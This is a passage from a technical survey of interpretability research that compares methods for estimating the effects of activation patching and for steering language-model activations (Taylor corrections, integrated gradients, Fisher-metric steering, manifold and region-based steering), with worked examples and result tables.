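| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

One second-order step reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task (0.765), but attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

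The exception was the names task in Pythia-410M, where the error more than doubled. The displacements were too large for a single second-order step, so the correction overshot. It also worsened the ranking of the top five heads, lowering a standard measure of ranking quality from a perfect 1.00 to 0.70. Using five sub-steps brought the error below that of plain attribution patching. In two other combinations of task and model, the ranking measure fell from 1.00 to 0.87 even though the average error improved.

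On factual statements, every method left large errors. Integrated gradients should get closer to the true effect with more steps, but for Pythia-410M on the names task, their error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from a source that no Taylor correction can address.

Better estimates for single components usually helped find *circuits*, sets of components that together produce a behaviour. On a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, five-step corrections beat attribution patching and a version of integrated gradients on two measures in five of six combinations of task and model. In the sixth, the names task in Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients did best on one measure and attribution patching on the other.

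First-order estimates of the effect of patching the whole residual stream of Pythia-410M had a median error of 45.4%, which one second-order step reduced to 13.6%. Changes along single directions were much easier to predict. Zhang and Wang estimated the effects of about 2,500 sparse-autoencoder features at each of two layers in GPT-2, and their first-order estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects. However, these features changed only as much as they naturally do between two prompts, and steering often makes larger changes.

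### Where the curvature comes from

A cheaper correction might use only the curvature of the activation function at the patched neuron. If f is that function, z its input and F the rest of the network, the chain rule gives

d²m/dz² = F″(f(z)) f′(z)² + F′(f(z)) f″(z)

Zhang and Wang compared the full second derivative with f″(z) alone. The full derivative was 2 to 66 times as large across three models, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with f″(z) alone produced errors above 750%. Based on these results, they attribute most of the Taylor estimate's error to the later layers, which a local correction ignores.

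Their results for neurons suggest this is only partly right. Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function has the same true effect. In Pythia-410M, however, the median first-order error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it, so most of the error arose in the activation function. The failed correction left out the factor F′ as well as the first term, so its failure does not show that local curvature is unimportant. The simplest remedy for neurons is to take the gradient after the activation function, where a second-order step improved the estimates by only 2 to 7%.

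### Averaging gradients along the path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient over the whole path instead of using its value at the start. Its example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½, and multiplying it by the displacement of 2 gives the full difference.

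Each coordinate's score is its displacement times its average derivative along the path, and the scores add up to the total change in the output. In practice, a sum over a finite number of points replaces the average, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest 20 to 300 gradient calculations. In the logistic example, gradients at the midpoints of six sub-steps are enough to give −0.498 without second derivatives.

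Integrated gradients and multi-step corrections both need many backward passes when a researcher wants the separate effect of every component. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps for each head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Actually patching each head takes only 1,024 forward passes and gives the exact effect. Researchers can share the passes by changing all the components together, but this divides a joint effect among the components, and each one's share can differ from its effect when changed alone.

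The same problem affects the Hessian correction. If δ contains the displacements of many components, the part of Hδ for one component also includes its interactions with all the others, which do not contribute to the effect of patching it alone. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measured these interactions for the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on the names task. For the median head, their combined size was 77 times the head's own curvature.

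### Changing the backward pass

Several methods correct the estimate with little extra compute by changing how the model computes gradients. One of the two parts of AtP\* deals with saturated attention. It computes the new attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, then uses the first-order estimate for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

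The second part, *GradDrop*, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If a component has effects of 1.0 and −0.9 along two paths, they nearly cancel, but blocking a layer on the second path leaves the 1.0 in the estimate. The average measures a component's importance but not whether it raises or lowers the metric. *AtP* recommends both parts for a single pair of prompts. Averaging over many prompts already reduces cancellation, so in that case the first part is enough for attention and plain attribution patching is enough for neurons.

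*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, an older method for explaining image classifiers. In the backward pass, it treats the length that each normalisation layer divides by as a constant. It does the same with Φ(x) in activation functions of the form x·Φ(x), such as the GELU. The Qwen2 and Gemma models tested in the paper multiply two activation-dependent quantities inside each multilayer perceptron, and RelP halves the gradient through that product. It leaves the gradient through attention unchanged. It then multiplies the resulting coefficients by the displacement, as in attribution patching.

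On 100 prompts from the names task, the correlation between estimated and real patching effects for the outputs of GPT-2 small's multilayer perceptrons rose from 0.195 with attribution patching to 0.992 with RelP. It rose from 0.753 to 0.968 for the residual stream, but fell slightly for attention outputs, from 0.979 to 0.962. The largest model tested, Qwen2-7B, had the weakest results, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 even with RelP. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that are all three times too large would still have a correlation of 1. On Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits for subject–verb agreement that reproduced the behaviour about as well as those found with ten-step integrated gradients.

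| Method | Change to attribution patching | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order correction | Adds ½ δᵀHδ | One backward pass per sub-step for the Hessian-vector product, plus a new gradient for each sub-step after the first |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients along the path | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| AtP\* | Recomputes attention weights and blocks one layer at a time | Under two forward passes, plus up to one backward pass per layer |
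| RelP | Treats some nonlinear factors as constants | None |

The first two costs apply to each component if the estimates are to exclude interactions.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) makes similar changes in a method called GIM. GIM treats the normalisation length as a constant, halves the gradient at products, and computes the softmax gradient as if attention were spread more evenly. In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the typical error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, compared with 1.0% for one second-order step. But it increased the error for the five most important heads in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Zhang and Wang also report a typical error of 2.9% for AtP\*, but they describe GradDrop differently from the original paper, so this figure may not apply to the original method.

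### Learning the error from a few real patches

In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues instead use a small sample of neurons to correct the estimates for the rest. This can work because the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. They patch 64 neurons in a layer, chosen from across the range of first-order estimates, and add the median error to the estimates for all unmeasured neurons. They use another 192 patches to replace the largest estimates with exact values.

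The comparison used layers of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. For the names task, the total error relative to the total true effect was as follows.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Real patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Five second-order steps for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Sample-based correction | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Real patches for all neurons | 0% | 125 |

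The five-step correction took longer than patching every neuron, and it removed only a small part of the total error because it left the other 14,080 estimates unchanged. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

Errors can also recur from one prompt to the next. On factual statements, corrections learned from 50 earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79% without any new patches. On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%, so a learned correction is worth checking against some real patches before it is used.

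### Exact reproduction with frozen factors

Treating nonlinear factors as constants can also turn a whole language model into a linear calculation for one text. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezes the lengths in the normalisation layers, the nonlinear factor in each activation function and the attention weights at the values they take for that text. The derivative of what remains is the *detached Jacobian*, J⁺, with one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's final activation y:

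y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ

In models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, this reproduced the final activation with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce it. Golden found that a few directions account for most of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", several of them corresponded to plausible next words such as "most".

The detached Jacobian's accuracy at one input does not carry over to nearby inputs, as the function f(x) = x·x shows. At x = 3, freezing one factor leaves 3x, which gives the correct output of 9. Multiplying the ordinary derivative by the input gives 6 × 3 = 18, which is wrong. If x rises to 3.1, the true output is 9.61. The ordinary derivative predicts 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.60, while the frozen function gives 9.30. The frozen function misses about half of the increase because it holds one factor fixed when both change. Golden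 acknowledges that the detached Jacobian reproduces the output only at the input where the matrices were computed.

The example also illustrates an objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raise against relevance propagation. A network that squares x in one operation and one that multiplies x by itself compute the same function, but only the second has a factor to freeze. The result can therefore depend on the network's implementation as well as the function it computes.

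Reproducing one output is also a weak test, because many matrices pass it. For any nonzero input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly, regardless of how the model computes y. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it is computed from the model's actual weights. It gives the effect of a change in the input, assuming that attention weights, lengths and activation factors stay fixed. For a real perturbation, that assumption may be nearly true or badly wrong. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested a similar assumption about lengths and activation factors by comparing their estimates with real patches. Golden's reproduction error cannot replace that kind of comparison.

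## Measuring an activation change by its effect on the output

A Taylor estimate predicts how a given step will change the output, but comparing two directions also requires a way to tell when steps along them are the same size. The usual measure is Euclidean length, which depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, as the first section explained.

Steps of equal length can also have different effects on the output. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their logits are equal. A unit step along one direction raises both logits by 2, which leaves each token's probability at 50%. A unit step along another direction raises the first logit by 2 and lowers the second by 2, which raises the first token's probability to about 98%. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) argues that the distance between two activations with the same output distribution should be zero, whatever their Euclidean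 distance. The KL divergence between output distributions meets this requirement.

### The pulled-back Fisher matrix

Let y be the final activation and wᵢ the unembedding vector of token i. The softmax probabilities are

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·y − A(y)), where A(y) = ln Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·y)

If y moves to y + Δ, inserting these probabilities into the definition of the KL divergence gives

D = A(y + Δ) − A(y) − w̄·Δ

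where w̄ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the current probabilities. This average is also the gradient of A, so the first-order terms cancel. They have to, because the divergence is zero at Δ = 0 and never negative. To second order, what remains is

D ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ, where H = Σᵢ pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ

Here H is the Hessian of A rather than of an output metric. It is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the model's current prediction, also called the *Fisher information*. With two plausible tokens, the formula reduces to ½p₁(1 − p₁) times the squared change in the logit difference. At p₁ = 0.5, changing the logit difference by 1 gives an estimate of 0.125 nats, close to the exact value of 0.120. At p₁ = 0.99, the same change gives an estimate of 0.005 nats.

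Now suppose the intervention adds δ to an activation h at an earlier layer. The final activation moves by about Jδ, where J = ∂y/∂h is the Jacobian of the layers in between. Substituting Jδ for Δ gives

D ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

G is the *pulled-back Fisher matrix*. J describes how the step changes as it passes through the remaining layers, and H describes how much the final prediction responds. The curvature of those layers, which caused much of the error in first-order estimates, affects this formula only from the third order onwards. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) describes this way of carrying a distance measure back through a network as standard.

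### From a gradient to a displacement

Suppose a probe β reads a concept from the final activation. The gradient of its score with respect to the earlier activation h is q = Jᵀβ, so any step with q·δ = ρ raises the score by ρ, to first order. Among these steps, the one that disturbs the output least minimises ½δᵀGδ. At the minimum, Gδ must be a multiple of q, which gives

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (q·G⁻¹q)

This is the conversion v = M⁻¹w from reading vector to displacement, with G as the measure of length.

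For example, let G be diagonal with entries 9 and 1, let q = (1, 1), and aim for a shift of ρ = 0.1. The Euclidean rule takes the step (0.05, 0.05), which changes the output by ½(9 × 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.0125 nats. Stepping along G⁻¹q = (1/9, 1) instead gives (0.01, 0.09), which changes the output by 0.0045 nats. The second step is longer in Euclidean terms, but it changes the output only 36% as much because it is mostly along the coordinate to which the output is less sensitive. If q were (1, 0), both rules would give the same step. The correction therefore helps only when the concept's gradient is spread over directions to which the output is unequally sensitive.

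*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a step produces the same concept shift as the best step but differs from it by e, it changes the output by exactly ½eᵀGe more under the second-order estimate. In the example, e is (0.04, −0.04) and the extra change is 0.008. If e lies in a direction where G is nearly zero, the extra change is negligible, so a steering vector can be at a large angle to the best one and work almost as well. A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that their effects differ.

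The formula minimises the total change in the output, both intended and unintended. After "He is my", an ideal edit towards female words would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Park and colleagues (2026) prove that minimising the total change also minimises the unintended part if every pair like "father" and "mother" has the same odds and the probe's score determines those odds. Real predictions meet these conditions only approximately.

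G often has no usable inverse. When a model assigns nearly all the probability to a few tokens, H reflects only the differences between those tokens' unembedding vectors. If "father" and "uncle" are the only plausible tokens, H contains no information about the difference between "father" and "mother". Researchers therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix to G before inverting it. A large multiple turns the result towards the plain gradient q, as shrinkage turned the discriminant towards the mean difference.

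### Inner products for the final layer

At the final layer, J is the identity, so G equals H. The covariance rule from the first section, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2023 as the *causal inner product*, has a similar form but weights every token in the vocabulary equally.

Averaging differences between unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", gives a reading vector w for a concept, in this case gender. The dot product of w with the final activation tracks how much more likely the model is to output the female word of a pair than the male one. Unlike a trained probe, w does not depend on any texts, so it cannot pick up confounds from them.

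To get a displacement, Park and colleagues consider a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that the word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If v₁ and v₂ are the displacements for these two concepts, they therefore assume that the word's scores along v₁ and v₂ are uncorrelated:

v₁ᵀCv₂ = 0

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Together with the requirement that each displacement leaves the other concept's reading unchanged, this leads to v = C⁻¹w. The argument actually leaves one scale factor per concept undetermined, and Park and colleagues make the simplest choice. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent recipe: multiply the unembedding vectors by C^(−1/2), then use ordinary lengths and angles.

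Park and colleagues tested the rule on 27 concepts in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. For every concept except "thing to part", the differences between paired words pointed in similar directions. Adding the male-to-female displacement to the model's activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five, but hardly changed the relative probabilities of "king" and "King".

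Park and colleagues also found that the directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, and they took this as support for that inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such near-perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the steering results are better evidence.

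The causal inner product gives the same displacement for every text. In 2026, Park and colleagues replaced C with H, which depends on the current prediction. Their earlier work judged steering by logit differences. They argue that this measure can miss changes in probability, because an edit can preserve the logit difference between "king" and "King" while making both less probable.

Dual steering changes the activation y so that the average unembedding vector w̄, rather than y itself, moves along the probe direction β. A small change Δ in y must then satisfy HΔ = εβ, where ε is the step size, so Δ points along H⁻¹β.

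Moving in a straight line between two final activations y can make a token likely even if it is unlikely at both ends. Moving in a straight line between the averages w̄ has a different effect. Suppose one context gives "Paris" 90%, "the" almost 10% and "Berlin" 0.01%, and another gives the same probabilities with the two cities swapped. Halfway between the two activations, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its two values, so "the" gets 84%. Halfway between the two averages, the prediction is an even mixture, with 45% for each city and 10% for "the".

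Park and colleagues saw probability move to an unrelated word in a similar way when they steered Gemma-3-4B from base verbs to third-person forms. In a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", adding the probe's weights moved much of the probability to the word "to" partway through the steering. Dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". It also preserved unrelated predictions better across the other concepts they tested, including verb tense and a switch from English to French. Adding a mean difference of activations sometimes kept the overall divergence low too, but it could still reorder the unrelated tokens.

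### Steering at intermediate layers

Most steering happens many layers before the softmax, so Wang and colleagues used the full matrix G at layers 3, 6, 9 and 11 of GPT-2 small, layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3-8B, and layers 6, 18 and 27 of Qwen3-8B. Their three concepts were changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". For each concept, they selected 50 web texts (100 for Qwen) in which the model's three most likely next tokens were all relevant verb forms.

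Wang and colleagues used each method to raise the share of the target form to 30, 50, 70 and 90%, then compared the *off-target KL divergence*, which measures the change in the relative probabilities of all other tokens. The table gives the median ratio of each alternative's divergence to FishBack's and, in brackets, the percentage of cases in which FishBack's was lower. It excludes the deepest layer of the two larger models.

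| Alternative | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference over many pairs | 1.42 (68.7) | 2.22 (69.0) | 1.77 (71.3) |
| Difference of one pair | 6.52 (93.9) | 3.50 (84.5) | 2.93 (85.0) |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 (80.1) | 3.08 (77.9) | 3.61 (87.6) |
| ReFT, a trained intervention | 2.67 (87.2) | 2.20 (71.1) | 1.93 (70.3) |
| Representation surgery | 1.97 (81.0) | 2.75 (76.6) | 2.11 (74.5) |
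| Euclidean version of FishBack | 1.30 (80.1) | 1.79 (70.3) | 2.45 (86.7) |
| Best of the five others in each case | 1.25 (63.5) | 1.64 (64.3) | 1.49 (66.9) |

The Euclidean version keeps the gradient q and the step-by-step procedure but replaces G with the identity matrix. Its higher divergence is the best evidence that G itself helps, not only the use of a gradient through the later layers.

Carrying H back through the Jacobian, J, also matters. When Wang and colleagues used H at earlier layers without J, the off-target divergence was 1.35 to 2.72 times as high as with G in GPT-2 small and 1.41 to 3.56 times as high in Qwen. In Llama, too few cases reached all the targets to support a firm conclusion. In both larger models, the step computed with H stayed close to the direction of q, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.95.

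Wang and colleagues tested a modified version of G⁻¹q, because the exact vector sometimes changes the concept very slowly. They fixed the step's cosine similarity with q at 0.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.5 in the larger models, and used G only to choose the rest of the direction. The results therefore support correcting the gradient with G, but they do not test the theoretical optimum.

The off-target measure is also limited, because the selected texts gave verb forms at least 70% of the probability and the measure covers only how the rest is divided. Wang and colleagues justify the measure by assuming that the concept's tokens have a small share of the probability, but they chose texts in which that share is large.

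The comparison includes only cases where both methods reached the target. In Qwen, FishBack reached 68 to 75% of targets, against 41 to 58% for the five existing methods and 23 to 36% for the Euclidean version. At layer 3 of GPT-2 small, the difference of one pair reached only 13% of targets, so its ratio describes the few cases where it worked.

FishBack's advantage almost disappeared about three-quarters of the way through the larger models. Of the 18 comparisons at each layer (three concepts against six alternatives), FishBack was significantly better in only one at layer 24 of Llama and two at layer 27 of Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to G's eigenvalues being more even at these layers, which leaves less to correct. The ratio between the largest and smallest measured eigenvalues was 3 times smaller than at the early layer in Llama and 40 times smaller in Qwen. In GPT-2 small,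 this ratio stayed high, and FishBack did best at layer 11, where it was significantly better in all 18 comparisons.

Computing G exactly is impractical at 8 billion parameters. With 4,096 coordinates, building J alone would take thousands of Jacobian–vector products at every step. Wang and colleagues instead compute Gv for a chosen vector v, in three operations:

1. Run the later layers on h + εv and h − εv, for a small ε, and use the difference to estimate Jv.
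2. Multiply by H, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens.
3. Run one backward pass to multiply by Jᵀ.

From 140 such products they estimate the 50 most important directions of G, then solve for the step within those directions. This takes 280 partial forward passes and 140 backward passes for each text. They keep J fixed during the 30 steering steps because recomputing it took about 30 times as long and gave worse results. The experiments took 86 seconds of GPU time per case in Llama and 123 seconds in Qwen, whereas a mean difference, once computed, requires one vector addition per token. The extra compute may be worthwhile for measuring how much a fixed vector disturbs the output, but it is hard to justify for steering every response.

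### Curves fitted to activations

G does not penalise leaving the region where a model's activations normally lie, as long as the output hardly changes. It can therefore favour long steps to activations the model would never produce on its own. Geometry fitted to real activations addresses this problem directly and also suits concepts that do not lie on one line.

Days of the week are the standard example. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point 154 degrees apart, so no single vector represents "one day later". A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre of the circle, far from every day.

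In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and fitted a second curve to the model's output distributions. To steer the model, they replaced the activation with successive points along either the first curve or a straight line between the same endpoints.

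The table shows how well distances between activations matched distances along the output curve, and how far the steered outputs strayed from that curve.

| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
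| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues then chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were, with R² values of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This suggests that output-based and activation-based geometry often lead to similar paths. However, the search covered only 32 principal components of the natural activations, so it could not have found solutions outside them.

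That restriction matters because the outputs alone leave most of the path undetermined. A distribution over seven days and "anything else" has seven degrees of freedom, so a pulled-back matrix for these outputs has rank at most 7 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Moving along any direction in the matrix's null space has no measured effect on the output to second order. The fitted curve determines the rest of the path by staying close to activations the model normally has.

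The same approach works for concepts with two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid, showed the model random walks over it, and fitted a surface to the activations. Moving along one coordinate of this surface changed the predicted row or column and mostly preserved the other. But in all these tasks they knew the arrangement of the concept in advance, and the concept could be read directly from the model's next token. They have not tested behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy, where no such arrangement is known.

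### Local regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, need neither labels nor a known order. They model activations as a collection of up to 32,000 overlapping regions. An activation in region k is

h = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the region's centre, the ten columns of W_k span the main directions of variation around it, and z contains the coordinates along those directions. They fitted this model, a *mixture of factor analysers*, to 100 million activations at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

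One region in Llama covered film and television genres, and its local directions separated fantasy, television series and detective stories. Broader concepts often spanned several regions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. On this view, a concept such as emotion is a group of neighbouring regions, including ones for happiness and surprise, so a single direction cannot describe it.

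To steer towards a region, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way to its centre:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ_k

The displacement α(μ_k − h) depends on the starting activation, h. Activations on opposite sides of a region therefore move in opposite directions, whereas a fixed steering vector would move them in the same direction.

One benchmark rates generated text on its fluency and on how well it expresses a concept. Region centres scored about twice as high on it as sparse-autoencoder directions in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. They also beat mean differences in most settings, but scored lower than a trained steering vector and a plain prompt. Each unsupervised method was tested on the concepts it had found, so some of the gap may reflect easier concepts.

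Shafran and colleagues tested whether swapping parts of the representation between prompts could change a specific variable, and found that the centres alone were not always enough. Using only the centres worked about as well as using the whole model of regions for the continent, country or language associated with a place in Gemma. But accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions when the variable was the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

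The mean difference, these regions and the activation curves of Wurgaft and colleagues all depend only on the layers up to the activation. G does depend on the later layers, and it varies from one activation to the next, so a series of small steps can follow a curved path. But each step still follows the gradient of a chosen score, and Wang and colleagues tested only concepts with two values.

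## Why a readable direction may not change behaviour

A probe's accuracy does not reliably predict the effect of intervening on its direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies capitulation, in which a model gives in to pressure from a user. Ablating one direction in Qwen-7B reduced capitulation by about a quarter. The same procedure had no effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although the probe performed about as well there.

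The pulled-back Fisher matrix G partly explains this, because it predicts how much a step changes the output. But a large change may have nothing to do with the concept. Shafran and Geva therefore represent the concept by a set of tokens, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and measure its expression by the total probability P of those tokens. The effect of a small step on P is a product of three factors, so a direction from which the concept can be read perfectly can still have little effect on P if any factor is close to zero.

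### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Let r be a vector with a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for every other token, so that P = r·p. A step v changes the logits by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. Passing this change through the softmax gives

ΔP ≈ Cov_p(r, Jv)

where the covariance weights each token by its current probability. P rises if the logits of the concept's tokens rise by more than the average logit does. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

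ΔP ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

*Capacity*, σ_p(Jv), measures how unevenly the step changes the logits, and is zero if every logit changes by the same amount. It equals √(vᵀGv), so it contains the same information as the KL estimate from G.

*Responsiveness*, σ_p(r), does not depend on the direction. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens, because r contains only zeros and ones. It is 0.5 when P is 50%, about 0.1 when P is 1%, and about 0.01 when P is 0.01%.

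*Alignment*, Corr_p(r, Jv), runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the step favours the concept's tokens over the others.

Suppose the concept is "green", and the model gives "green" a probability of 20%, "blue" 50% and "red" 30%. A step that raises only the logit of "green", by 2, has a capacity of 0.80, a responsiveness of 0.40 and an alignment of 1, so the estimated change in P is 0.32. Another step raises the logit of "green" by 1 and that of "blue" by 2. Its capacity is slightly higher, at 0.87, but its alignment is −0.11, so the estimated change in P is −0.04 and "green" becomes less likely even though its logit rises.

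Shafran and Geva took a mean-difference direction for "green" and added it at one token position at a time in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They then calculated the effect on the probability that the next word is "green". Responsiveness is the same at every position because the prediction is the same. The last position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding the direction at "green", seven positions earlier, had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the last position.

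### How many directions reach the output

Shafran and Geva studied 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, at five depths in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1-mini completed each of 304 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once neutrally and once for every concept. Shafran and Geva used these texts to compute the mean differences and train the probes. They defined a concept's tokens as all tokens that occurred in its training completions but never in the neutral ones. With so few neutral sentences, these token lists probably include many words that have little to do with the concept.

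To count the directions that matter, they used the *participation ratio* of G's eigenvalues:

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. The median was 23 in Qwen, 25 in Gemma, 30 in Mistral and 47 in Llama, or about 1% of the number of coordinates. The median grew with depth, from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones. These few directions also change from one context to the next.

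A direction chosen without regard to the output can therefore miss most of the model's sensitivity. At equal length, mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions and 26% more than probes. A longer step can make up for low capacity, but only until the activation moves so far that the text deteriorates. Low capacity is probably not the only reason that probes steer badly, since Sadeghi and Becker found that directions closer to the mean difference steered better even when the side effect was held fixed.

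### Which tokens can gain probability

When a concept's tokens are very unlikely in a context, steering along any direction does little to raise their probability. Shafran and Geva steered with mean differences and with random directions at increasing strengths, and recorded which tokens gained probability. While fluency stayed at 0.8 or above on a 0-to-1 scale, about 94.5% of the gains went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5% before steering. Random directions produced the same pattern, so the limit seems to come from the context. Other tokens gained substantially only at strengths that pushed fluency below 0.6, and mostly in Llama and Mistral.

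However, Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the most likely 2.5% includes about 6,400 of them. Fluent steering seems unable to promote words that make no sense in the context, but that still leaves thousands of candidates.

### Best directions in different contexts

In a single context, one can calculate the direction that raises P most for a given change in the output:

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹∇P

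Shafran and Geva computed v* for each concept in eight neutral contexts, using the earlier formula for converting a gradient into a displacement, with the concept's probability as the score. In early layers, the eight vectors for a concept were almost perpendicular to each other. In later layers they were more alike, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

The analysis of FishBack showed that a large angle between two directions does not prove that they have different effects, so Shafran and Geva also swapped directions between contexts. In early layers, a direction from another context had less than a tenth of the alignment of the context's own best direction, and in later layers it had at most 40%.

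Some of this variation may come from using neutral contexts, where few of a concept's tokens are plausible and the plausible ones differ between sentences. As a result, v* may mostly promote whichever token fits. Each direction in the test was also optimised for a single context. A direction fitted to many contexts, as a mean difference usually is, could transfer better.

### When one factor is low

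Shafran and Geva tested how the factors affect real interventions by adding a mean difference at one of the last eight token positions in 16,000 passages of web text. For each factor, they compared the top quarter of cases with the bottom quarter. The effect on P was 84% smaller when only capacity was low, and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low, than when all three factors were high. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely.

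The difference between these percentages reflects how widely each factor varied in these texts. It is not evidence that responsiveness matters more than capacity, because halving any factor halves the product. The product is the first-order effect by definition, but the experiment adds evidence that steps of a realistic size follow the derivative reasonably well.

In a more demanding test, Shafran and Geva used the product to choose where to steer. As the model generated text, they added the vector at only a quarter of the token positions, choosing these again for each new token. The table gives the average score, which combines ratings for expressing the concept and for fluency on a scale from 0 to 1.

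| Model | Random positions | Highest predicted effect | Lowest predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Steering at the positions with the highest predicted effect beat steering at random positions in 19 of 20 settings. The vector was the same each time, so the gain came entirely from the choice of positions.

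### Causal probes

If a probe steers badly because its weights lie mostly in low-capacity directions, restricting the probe to high-capacity directions should help. Shafran and Geva call the result a *causal probe* and train it as follows:

1. Average G over the training texts, counting effects on the current prediction and up to seven later ones.
2. Take the 128 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
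3. Train a logistic probe on the labels, and project its weights back onto the space spanned by these eigenvectors after every update.

The median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, though it could have fallen much further. In the earlier two-dimensional example where the output depended only on h₁, the same restriction would have forced the probe onto (1, 0) and lowered its AUROC from 0.93 to 0.64. In the real models, the directions that influence the output must contain most of the information about the concept, even though ordinary probe training does not favour them.

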